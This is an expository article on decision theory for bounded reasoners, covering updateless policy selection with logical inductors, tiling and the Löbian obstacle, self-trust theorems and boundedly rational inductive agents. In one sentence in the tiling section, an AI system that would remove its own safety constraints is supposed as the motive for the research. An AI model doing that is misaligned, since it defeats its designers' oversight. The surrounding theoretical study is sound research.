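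The agent and the predictor each use a logical inductor. The bits are sentences that arithmetic can't settle, and the predictor learns them much later than the agent does. For example, if the predictor learns the ith bit only after day 2^i, on day 1,000 it knows nine of the thousand bits that the agent knows. In every other respect the predictor is far stronger. It foresees the agent's exploration, and Garrabrant assumes that it knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of the bit.

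The agent has four possible policies:

| Policy | Reward if the bit is 0 | Reward if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that acts on what it knows settles on the second-worst policy. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would do in a different case, so its actual choice can't change it, and taking the $10 is better by 0.005. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, and taking the $10 is again better by 0.005. Exploration confirms both comparisons. The agent therefore takes the $10 on nearly all days, the predictor predicts this, and the average reward is about 0.010.

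The agent would do better if it never learned the bit. It would then expect (5 + 50)/1000 = 0.055 from taking the $5 and 0.010 from taking the $10, so it would take the $5.

The day before it learns the bit, the agent would like to commit to taking the $5 if the bit is 0. The commitment loses 0.005 if the bit is 0 and gains 0.100 if it is 1, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a 1 is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The agent is not reflectively stable, because it would choose to replace its own way of deciding.

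Garrabrant considers the problem very important, though he admits it may seem contrived, because situations like it come up all the time. People who have no secret may refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that the same refusal reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players likewise have to consider what their play with one hand reveals about how they would play another.

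### Choosing a policy from the prior

Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, solves the problem for an ordinary Bayesian. The agent uses its prior to choose a policy, a function from possible observations to actions, instead of choosing the best action given what it has observed. With a prior of 50% for each value of the bit, it compares the four averages in the table and picks the policy that averages 0.0575. It then uses the bit only to look up the action that policy prescribes. Soares and Fallenstein count this way of choosing among the recent insights that point towards a better decision theory.

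The best-known example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails has no reason to pay, but an updateless agent pays because a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the disagreement between an agent's earlier and later selves as a change of goals. Before the toss, the agent weighs gains on heads against losses on tails. After seeing tails, it gives the heads worlds no weight, so in effect it has a different utility function. The agent can't avoid this by caring only about the real world, because its observations are always compatible with many worlds and it has to decide how to trade them off. A fixed prior keeps those weights the same.

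The difficulty arises when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether a remote digit of π is even. A logical inductor has no prior to return to. Its prices change when traders finish calculations, so removing the published theorems doesn't restore its earlier prices. Those early prices may be arbitrary, and a policy chosen with them could be terrible. By the time the prices are good, they may already reflect the digit. Conditioning on a different digit is then counterpossible and requires dividing by a price close to zero. Garrabrant's example reproduces this problem by letting the agent's traders look up the bit, so the prices would reflect it even if the deductive process never published it.

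An ordinary updateless agent starts out with all the reasoning power it will ever have, so it can choose all its responses at the start. A bounded agent starts out weaker than it will later become. It can't work out in advance how to respond to every possible calculation, so it has to choose a program whose behaviour it only partly understands.

### Leaving out the theorems

Universal inductors looked like a way to recover a prior, because they start with no theorems and add them by conditioning. *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* divides an agent into one part that outputs logical facts and another that chooses a policy for responding to them. The second part evaluates each policy by its expected utility across bit strings in which the agent adopts it. Since this part doesn't condition on the facts, it seems to choose without knowing them.

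This works for uncertainty about which theory is true. If a bit stands for an axiom that the agent's other axioms leave open, the inductor gives weight to both values, and the agent can choose a policy that accounts for both. But a universal inductor also learns the results of computations. A short program prints the binary digits of π, while a string that matches π for a long time and then differs usually needs a longer program. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to a string that starts like π continuing like π, even without any information linking the string to arithmetic.

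Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about a universal inductor that has conditioned on just enough arithmetic to define a remote binary digit of π. At an early stage, the inductor assigns a probability of about 50% to the digit being 1. At a much later stage, the probability is close to 0 or 1. The inductor has conditioned on the same statements at both stages, but by the later one its traders have had time to compute the digit. Anyone who uses a universal inductor as a prior therefore still has to choose a stage at which the traders have computed enough but not too much.

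### Letting an earlier market choose

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, makes that choice explicit. To act on day n, the agent first runs its inductor only to a much earlier day m = f(n), such as the logarithm of n. It uses the early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later prices P_n as input and outputs an action. Apart from exploration, it picks the policy p with the highest value of

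E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ).

The formula refers to an unspecified day x because the early market may not yet trade sentences about anything as large as n. With f(n) = log₂ n, rounded down, every day from 1,024 to 2,047 uses the market of day 10. That market estimates how well a policy does on an unspecified day x with f(x) = 10, and the action a policy gives can still depend on the exact day.

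The list of policies has to grow slowly. If the list is long and the policies are poorly understood, the market has probably overrated the one with the highest estimate. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can find the policies near the top and bet that they will do worse than expected. Demski doesn't work out the rate but thinks it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

On day 1,048,576 of Garrabrant's problem, the early market is the one from day 20, which has only the first 20 bits. It gives the current bit a probability of 50%, so once it has learned how the rewards work, it should choose the policy worth 0.0575. The later market then supplies the bit. Similarly, Demski's agent learns to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of π, as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute.

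The method also helps when the agent is stronger than its predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can run the inductor only to day g(n), which is before day n. An agent that acts on its latest prices can calculate the forecast exactly, so it treats the forecast as fixed and takes both sums. If the agent instead chooses its policy using the market from day f(n), and f(n) is sufficiently smaller than g(n), the predictor can reproduce that choice. The early market's prices then reflect that a policy of leaving the small sum fills the closed box. The predictor can also use its later market to predict the agent's exploration, which was not possible when the agent's own prices served as the predictor.

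In Demski's flower-planting example, the choice must come even earlier. A programmer examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never having existed. The early market must choose before it knows that the agent exists. If the market's axioms already describe the agent or contain the agent's sensory data, the market may infer that the programmer has run the code, and it then has no reason to choose a policy of planting flowers.

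Policy selection fails in Troll Bridge. However slowly f grows, the early market eventually has the harmful proof and chooses a policy of not crossing. The method also commits the agent to the early market's choice. The chosen policy may be sophisticated enough to include considering alternatives, but this isn't guaranteed. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", but says it solves more problems than any other he knows of.

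### How early is early enough

A slower f covers easier mathematical facts but also slows learning. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent starts using the day-20 market on day 1,048,576. If f takes the logarithm twice, the agent doesn't reach that market until day 2^1,048,576. Demski outlines theorems about what happens as n grows, but they give no guidance about which f to use.

Suppose that b_n is 1 if a particular random number near 10^100 is prime, and that both the agent and the predictor can check small divisors but only the agent can run a full test. The agent has to decide whether to commit to taking the $5 if the number isn't prime. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so an agent that has checked nothing should decline, because the probability of a prime is below 1/21. If it finds no divisor below 100, the probability is about 1 in 28, which is still too low. If it finds none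 below 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 19, and it should commit. After a full test, it would go back to taking the $10 whatever the result. It isn't obvious how much checking the agent should do before it decides.

Part of the answer is that an agent should use any information that the predictor holds fixed when the predictor considers the other case. Suppose that in a mugging, the predictor pays the agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. A clue is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time. Always paying earns the agent 50 cents on average. Paying only when the clue is 1 earns 62.5 cents on average if the predictor considers the other value of the bit with the same clue. If the predictor changes the clue too, the agent should choose its policy before looking at the clue.

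This rule requires the agent to know what the predictor holds fixed and to have some idea of how hard a fact is to compute. An agent too weak to compute a digit is usually also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute. Unlike an agent restricted to short proofs, a logical inductor might learn from experience that such digits are hard to compute.

Richard Ngo suggested, in a comment under Demski's post, that an even earlier market could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that adding earlier markets protects better against learning too much, but gives more power to a market that knows too little. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because the useful knowledge an early market lacks and the harmful knowledge it avoids are both information it hasn't yet taken in. Separating them would require already knowing which facts to learn. Demski would try to follow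 human intuitions about which facts to set aside.

Competition can make the choice of stage worse. If two bargaining agents each gain by committing before working out what the other will do, each has a reason to use an earlier stage than it otherwise would. Both may then follow policies chosen using market prices that reflect very little information.

### A prior that stays thin

Benson-Tilsen would replace the early market with a fixed prior over logical facts, one that is thin enough to compute but rich enough to choose policies. He lists four requirements:

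- Computing the prior more precisely must not add new logical facts to it. A prior has taken in a fact once it starts to penalise worlds in which the fact is false.
- It must know, in some sense, what different policies lead to.
- It must be able to learn from the results of computations when the agent explicitly conditions on them.
- It should be thin rather than small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs, computed once and used to decide what to compute next. An agent that follows one may be stable, but all we can say about it is that it does whatever looked best at that moment.

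Such a prior would let updateless decision theory carry over almost unchanged. The prior could include some mathematical facts from the start, and the agent would then refuse to pay in counterfactual muggings based on those facts. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, because facts known from the start can't create a conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves.

Eisenstat's prior, which selected proofs can't sway forever, meets the first requirement. Its probabilities change only when someone announces a theorem, so computing them to more decimal places doesn't reveal a digit of π. But it does badly on the second requirement. If its sampling weights treat each basic sentence and its negation alike, it encodes no connection between an agent's policy and the resulting reward until an announcement links them. Announcing theorems about the consequences of policies would help, but those theorems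 might also imply the facts the agent was supposed to leave open.

A general system of counterfactuals might replace the single probability distribution. It would take a list of computations with assumed results and return a best guess about a world where they had those results. This avoids dividing by the probability of a false sentence, but someone still has to supply the guesses. Benson-Tilsen allows that a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone couldn't determine it.

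### Whether to pay for a digit that came out wrong

Some researchers doubt that agents should be updateless about logic at all. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside cases from mixed-upside cases, in which the benefit goes to possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, and whether paying is better depends entirely on the prior. A theory can provide only the all-upside benefits, as asymptotic decision theory did. Policy selection provides both kinds to a limited extent.

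If the known fact is a digit of π, a further objection is that the other case is impossible. To decide whether to pay the agent, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if an odd digit were even. Some of the agent's traders may compute π by methods the predictor doesn't recognise, or check their own results for tampering. If the predictor changes only the computations it recognises, one inductor may still believe that the digit is odd, realise that it is in a simulation, and pay. Another may be fooled into believing that the digit is even, and refuse. The predictor rewards only the first, although both would behave identically in reality. It therefore seems to reward agents for hiding their calculations rather than for choosing well.

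Another version of the problem avoids any tampering. Suppose that at noon nobody can compute whether the digit is even, and that by midnight everybody can. At noon, the predictor sets q to its probability that the agent will pay $1 at midnight if the digit is odd. At midnight, the agent receives $10 with probability q if the digit is even, and may pay $1 if it is odd. The predictor needs only an ordinary conditional probability, because at noon it doesn't yet know whether the digit is odd or even. An agent that predictably pays averages $4.50 and one that predictably refuses gets nothing, so at noon every agent that understands the offer would want to be one that pays.

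This reply shows that the problem can arise without anyone simulating false mathematics. It doesn't help with cases in which the predictor already knows the digit and has to imagine a different one. A discussion under *In defense of open minded UDT* raises a related doubt about whether an agent in the imagined case could ever discover the digit's true parity. One suggestion there is for the agent to stop accepting such offers on the day it would have found the digit anyway.

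Soto objects that updateless agents ignore information, and he expects them to do worse on average in complex environments. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that simply wants to maximise expected value under a given prior. But updateless agents may also commit themselves to incompatible demands, and he has seen no convincing argument that highly capable agents would converge on beliefs that prevent this.

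*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a compromise for agents that haven't thought of every relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new one, it revises its prior and reconsiders its plan using the revised prior. It can then abandon a commitment it made out of ignorance, but it still pays when a coin toss it had already considered goes against it. In mathematics, it is harder to separate learning the answer to an old question from becoming aware of a new possibility, because a single proof may do both.

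## Trusting a future self or a successor

An agent that chooses a policy early and leaves the details for later depends on a later self it can't fully predict. An agent that builds a successor is in the same position. Either agent can leave the later reasoner alone or interfere, for example by rewriting its program. Researchers say a decision procedure "tiles" if an agent that uses it never prefers to change it, so the same pattern repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Such an agent is reflectively stable.

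### Why one proof cannot vouch for the next

Suppose a builder takes an action only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and is about to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the builder can't foresee, so the builder has to argue in general terms. It would argue that the successor takes only actions it has proved safe, that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, and that the successor's actions are therefore safe.

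The builder can't prove the middle step, which requires "if arithmetic proves that action a is safe, then a is safe" for every a. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The builder could therefore approve the successor only by finding all the successor's proofs itself. This failure of trust between agents with the same axioms is usually called the Löbian obstacle (LessWrong, *Tiling Agents*).

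A builder can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. If the builder adds to arithmetic the axiom that everything arithmetic proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain arithmetic, but that successor can't approve another like itself. With ten such axioms, each covering the theory before it, these approvals can continue for ten generations, and each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its builder.

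Probability seemed to offer a way around the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't prove that any agent tiles. An agent that maximises expected value also doesn't have to certify every action its successor takes. It only has to expect that interfering would do no better. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024), Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach for this reason. He would rather prove properties of a whole system than a safety condition for each action.

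A logical inductor can gain confidence in axioms stronger than its own. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to trust ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, in the same limited way as it trusts arithmetic. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that a fast program can list, even if their shortest contradictions are extremely long. But a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

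### The self-trust theorem

What an inductor can have in place of a proof of soundness is a tendency to defer to its own later prices. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be an efficiently written sequence of sentences, and let f(n) be a suitable later day. For a probability p_n and a small margin δ_n > 0, define a weight w_n that depends on the price of φ_n on day f(n). The weight is 0 if that price is at most p_n and 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n, and it rises in a straight line in between. The theorem is

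E_n( 1(φ_n) · w_n ) ≳ p_n · E_n( w_n ),

where 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that tends to zero. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later price for φ_n will exceed p_n, it already gives φ_n a probability of about p_n or more.

Suppose the market expects tomorrow's price of φ to be 90 cents with probability 25% and 10 cents with probability 75%. Today's price is then about 30 cents. Let p be 0.8 and δ be 0.05. A later price of 90 cents has full weight and one of 10 cents has none, so the right side is 0.8 · 0.25, or 0.20. The joint claim "φ is true and tomorrow's price is 90 cents" must therefore be priced at about 20 cents or more. Dividing by 25% gives φ a probability of at least about 80%, conditional on tomorrow's price being 90 cents. A companion theorem gives a conditional probability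 of 90%.

To see why, suppose the joint claim cost only 15 cents. A trader could buy one share of it and sell 0.8 of a share in "tomorrow's price is 90 cents" for 20 cents, which leaves 5 cents. If tomorrow's price is 10 cents, both claims are worthless and the trader keeps the 5 cents. If it is 90 cents, the joint claim is worth as much as φ, so the trader sells its share for 90 cents, pays the 80 cents it owes and ends up 15 cents ahead.

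The weight has to be continuous because some sentences refer to their own later price. Let φ_n be true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. Like the price of χ, that later price is very close to 50 cents and looks equally likely to fall on either side. If it is 50 cents or more, φ_n is false, so the market should price "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" near zero. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false because it would require this price to be at least 0.5 · 0.5, or 25 cents.

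The continuous version avoids the contradiction. If p is 49 cents and δ is half a cent, later prices of 49.99 and 50.01 cents both have full weight. φ_n is true in the first case and false in the second, so its probability over both cases is about 50%, which is above the required 49%. The inductor can thus defer to its later prices in general and still expect its current estimate to be better when a sentence's truth depends on the exact later price.

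### Good beliefs and bad actions

Like the inductor's other guarantees, the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent today should trust tomorrow's prices. It also covers only claims that a polynomial-time program can generate. Claims about the agent's own history may not qualify, because working out what the agent did on each past day can take much longer.

Even perfect trust in later beliefs wouldn't mean approving of later actions. In the five-and-ten problem, the later market correctly predicts that the agent will take the $5, which is the worse choice. In the hidden-bit problem, the earlier agent knows that its later self will be right about the bit but still wants to commit that self to a policy.

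The value of an action can also depend on whether the agent defers. Suppose a later self will know which of two boxes contains $10. Leaving the choice to that self is worth $10, while locking in a guess today is worth $5. If someone pays $8 to agents that lock in their choice, locking in is worth $13, even though the later self's beliefs are no less accurate. A result about actions therefore has to restrict the environment as well as the agent's beliefs.

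### What Eisenstat proved for inductors

Sam Eisenstat has what Demski calls a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. The agent chooses 0 or 1 each day, and a known, computable function turns its infinite sequence of actions into a utility between 0 and 1. The first t actions fix this utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as t grows. Eisenstat therefore rescales the utility each day so that the current choice still matters. He also gives the traders a record of past actions so that they can find the right sentences to bet on.

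The agent puts each action into the utility function and takes the one with the higher expected result. It doesn't condition on the action, so it never has to divide by the tiny probability of a long sequence of unusual actions.

The theorem assumes that the agent values "whatever I do today" as highly, in the limit, as the action it actually takes. This must remain true, for some fixed number c, under all 2^c ways of altering the last few actions in the record. An efficiently computable function must also bound how quickly the two values converge. Let B be any fast program that lists actions. Eisenstat concludes that the agent's expected gain from following B for up to c days, before returning to its own rule, tends to zero or becomes negative.

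On a single day, the agent values its own unspecified action as highly as the action it takes, which it values at least as highly as B's. Traders can work out B's action because B is fast, so the market prices "whatever B does" correctly.

Longer comparisons apply the rule of no expected net update to expected utility. Suppose the agent considers following B for three days. After two days of B, it would still prefer its own third action to B's, since the assumption covers altered records. It can foresee this today, so three days of B look no better than two. Repeating the argument shows that they look no better than not following B at all. Nobody seems to have fully worked out the argument for one step, which concerns rates of convergence.

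The induction fails when the period of trust has to grow with time. Each extra day adds to the conditions that must all hold at the same time, and the later ones may take longer and longer to become accurate. If the condition for the kth day ahead becomes reliable only on day 2^k, then on day 1,024 the agent can trust itself for ten days, but a plan as long as its past would require it to trust itself for 1,024 days. The agent may then reject a long plan that would succeed if followed, because it doubts that it would follow the plan.

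B must also be blind. If B's actions depend on the inductor's future prices, traders can't work out those actions in advance and the proof fails. It fails for the same reason if B responds to an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate. The theorem therefore covers rivals that the agent can simulate but not a successor of similar power.

If the traders have an explicit record of only the last few days, the agent trusts its future self only about that far ahead. A later self that had forgotten switching to B would assume it had been acting as usual, so its opinion would no longer help the present agent judge the switch.

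The set-up also excludes predictors, because utility depends only on the actions. An agent of this type solves the five-and-ten problem and learns to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The main assumption can fail even without other agents. For example, if the environment simulates the agent and punishes whatever it does, "whatever I do" is worth 0, but each particular action may look worth 0.5.

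### Updateless agents that leave themselves alone

Demski's later results concern updateless agents with an ordinary prior. Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other within a stated range, it doesn't prefer to do so.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that uses UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes only that a policy's expected utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that rewrites the agent then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without the rewrite. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But the agent settles every action in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

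UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately. After observation o it takes the action a with the highest

E( u | π*(o) = a ),

where u is utility, π*(o) is the agent's response to o, and the expectation comes from the prior. This is more realistic, because the agent does some new reasoning in each situation, but its responses may not fit together. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then has to choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it is 90% sure that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so it presses red. An agent like this could gain by rewriting itself.

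One could exclude such traps by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they find this unsatisfying because the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Their main theorem has the same conclusion but uses five other assumptions. Call two responses to different observations the best pair if together they have the highest expected utility and the response to the present observation doesn't modify the agent.

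- Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Taking such an action is worth the same as pretending to take it, given that the agent would give the new response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule selects.
- The agent is certain that the other response which looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
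- If the agent knows only that its other response is the one in the best pair, and chooses its present response well, it expects at least the value of the best pair.

Suppose a robot could solder its circuits today so that it turns right tomorrow, and that this is worth 7. Pretending to solder and turning right anyway is also worth 7, so the best pair is worth at least 7. Suppose it is worth 8. The last assumption implies that the robot expects at least 8 if tomorrow's response comes from the best pair. The two before it imply that the robot is certain its ordinary rule will produce that response, so it expects at least 8 without soldering anything.

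The robot never has to predict which way it will turn. This satisfies what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that trust should not require knowing in advance what the trusted agent will do. But the last assumption comes close to violating that principle. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

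Eisenstat's theorem relies on much the same idea, since his agent has to value "whatever I do" as highly as the action it will take. An inductor could learn this about its normal behaviour, because a trader could profit from any lasting difference between the two values. But it gets no such correction about histories that never happened, and a decision to rewrite itself depends on those histories.

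The limit on self-modification is severe as well. Demski and colleagues expect to relax it but not remove it, because a learning agent can't observe all the results of a permanent change in any finite time. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026) describes a 2025 follow-up that no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

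### Carrying the theorem over to inductors

These proofs need a prior that can reason about its own expectations, and they don't account for limited computing power. An inductor's early prices make a poor prior. A bounded agent's beliefs also change as it thinks, so its policy has to map its complete list of prices to an action. But the inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that states all those prices is longer than any sentence it has priced. The market therefore has no price for the "observation" the agent should respond to.

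Eisenstat's unpublished construction, Bayesian logical induction, extends an inductor's prices to these long sentences. It makes the inductor's price changes count as Bayesian updates on its own later prices. This supplies a notion of observation, but the agent also needs sensible expectations about how it would respond to each observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further constraints would help. The first is that expected values add up correctly, and the second is that belief in a general claim carries over to its instances, including very long ones. They haven't proved a tiling theorem from these conditions.

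A web draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims a tiling result for a bounded rational inductive agent, which follows hypotheses that predict high reward and prove accurate when tested. The draft lets the agent underestimate the value of the best pair by ε. For example, an agent that undervalues its later choice by 20 cents might prefer a self-modification, but by no more than 20 cents. The draft argues that this error averages to zero as the agent learns. Its central version also assumes that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another, and that one response is best whatever the other is.

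This would be progress if the proofs hold up, but a guarantee about the average is weak here, because the agent could make an irreversible change on a single day. It could prefer to modify itself on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the average preference would still tend to zero.

Demski also considers trust between separate inductors. On the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, he proposes modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

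### Whether a decision theory has to endorse itself

Demski treats tiling as a test of rationality. If a decision theory recommends switching to a different one, he considers it in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent that can rewrite itself before the prediction would become one that takes only the opaque box. Demski also has a practical reason for wanting tiling. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints when it could, its designers have to keep it from ever getting the chance.

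Derek Parfit gave a reason to reject the test in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does under its influence is not. A causal theorist can say the same about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards a disposition and acquiring that disposition is the rational act. This reply is coherent, but if we accept it, we can learn little from causal decision theory about how an agent that can rewrite itself will end up choosing.

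Supporters of the test also have to exclude some problems. If an environment simulates an agent's original program and punishes whatever that program would do, even after the agent has rewritten itself, almost any agent has a reason to change. Demski and colleagues accept that every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, since an environment could punish tiling itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about which problems are fair, and a causal theorist may consider Newcomb's problem unfair.

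A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested avoiding the question by assuming that some level of an AI's learning algorithm stays fixed, which might make other desirable properties easier to prove. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, one can't rule out that agents with their own views about self-improvement will arise inside it.

Passing the test is not enough to make a decision theory good. The theorem about UDT 1.1 holds for every prior, however bad. An updateless agent whose prior treats the $10 as worthless takes the $5 and sees no reason to change, because it judges every possible change by the same prior.

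## Choosing by tested promises instead of market prices

An agent that never takes the $10 never learns what it is worth. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) requires a rational agent to find out, and calls such an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. A BRIA considers rules for choosing, each of which promises a reward, instead of putting prices on sentences. It can keep turning down a rule's high promises only if the rule has fallen short of them often enough in tests.

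### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise only that round's reward, ignoring any effect on later rounds. The theory doesn't define a reward for options the agent turned down, so it doesn't require answers to counterpossible questions.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an adversarial offer. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5 in this situation, and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and the option it didn't choose would always be better, so no such agent can choose the best option. But the rewards an agent actually receives follow a simple pattern. It gets 0.5 whenever it takes the sure option and nothing whenever it takes the other.

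A BRIA also estimates its reward in each round. A hypothesis has the same form as the agent, since in each round it recommends an option and promises a reward. The list of hypotheses can contain any rules that the agent is willing to consider, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time limit. Let e_t be the agent's estimate in round t, r_t its reward, and h_t the promise of a particular hypothesis. The agent rejects the hypothesis in that round if h_t is greater than e_t. A BRIA has to meet two requirements:

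- It must not keep overestimating its rewards. The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds must eventually stay below every positive margin.
- It must cover every hypothesis on the list. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, there must be a set of test rounds in which it took the recommended option and the promises failed. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over the test rounds so far, must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

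Suppose the agent can take either a ticket that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π or a sure amount x_t. An agent that always takes the ticket and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 doesn't overestimate on average, so the first requirement alone achieves little. Now suppose the agent also tests the hypothesis "take x_t", which promises x_t. Taking x_t always pays that amount, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, which means its estimate must eventually be at least x_t.

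Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x_t and 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much. It can do so only by taking the ticket when x_t is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x_t is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

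A simpler theory that dropped the promises and followed whichever hypothesis had brought the highest rewards would fail if the tests were biased. For example, an agent might test "take the largest number" when it can choose between 0.1 and 0.4, and "take the smallest number above one half" when it can choose between 0.6 and 0.9. The worse rule then earns 0.6 and the better one 0.4. If hypotheses make promises, "take the largest number" promises 0.4 in one round and 0.9 in the other, and keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it.

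### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by giving each hypothesis an account and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

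Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance given to all hypotheses per round, averaged over rounds, must tend to zero. For example, the ith hypothesis can receive 1/(n·i²) in each round n > i, so that the program handles only finitely many hypotheses at a time.

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6 and another always gives 0.2. An honest hypothesis recommends the first and promises 0.6. An overpromising hypothesis recommends the second and promises 0.9. Both hypotheses start with a balance of 1 and receive an allowance of 0.1/n in round n.

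| Round | Honest bid | Overpromising bid | Reward | Honest balance afterwards | Overpromising balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.2 | 1.100 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.6 | 1.150 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.6 | 1.183 | 0.483 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.2 | 1.310 | 0.208 |

The overpromising hypothesis wins the first round, and the bad result costs it most of its money. It then loses every auction until round 12, when its allowances have raised its balance just above 0.6. It wins again and loses money again. It next wins in round 629, and then at around round 34,000. The tests never stop, but their average loss per round tends to zero. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.7, so the record tends to minus infinity.

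The general proof tracks the account balances. When the agent overestimates its reward, the difference comes out of the winner's account. No balance ever falls below zero, so the total overestimation can't exceed the starting balances plus the allowances. Averaged over the rounds, this bound goes to zero. The agent rejects a hypothesis only if the hypothesis promised more than its balance. A hypothesis that is rejected infinitely often has therefore lost an unlimited amount of allowance on promises it didn't keep.

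The auction is much faster than the published logical inductor. If each hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps in round t, the BRIA needs about g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like, provided it can be computed quickly. About g(t) steps aren't enough if there are infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and estimates less than 1. If they were enough, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent won't take and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, which a BRIA can't do.

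### Rewards that a BRIA learns to get

The simplest theorem is about guaranteed rewards. Suppose that in each round t some option gives a reward of at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify both the option and L_t. Then, in the limit, the average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses is at least the average of L_t. Whenever the agent follows the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t, the agent receives at least L_t, so it can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. In the adversarial offer, the agent therefore takes the sure 0.5 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

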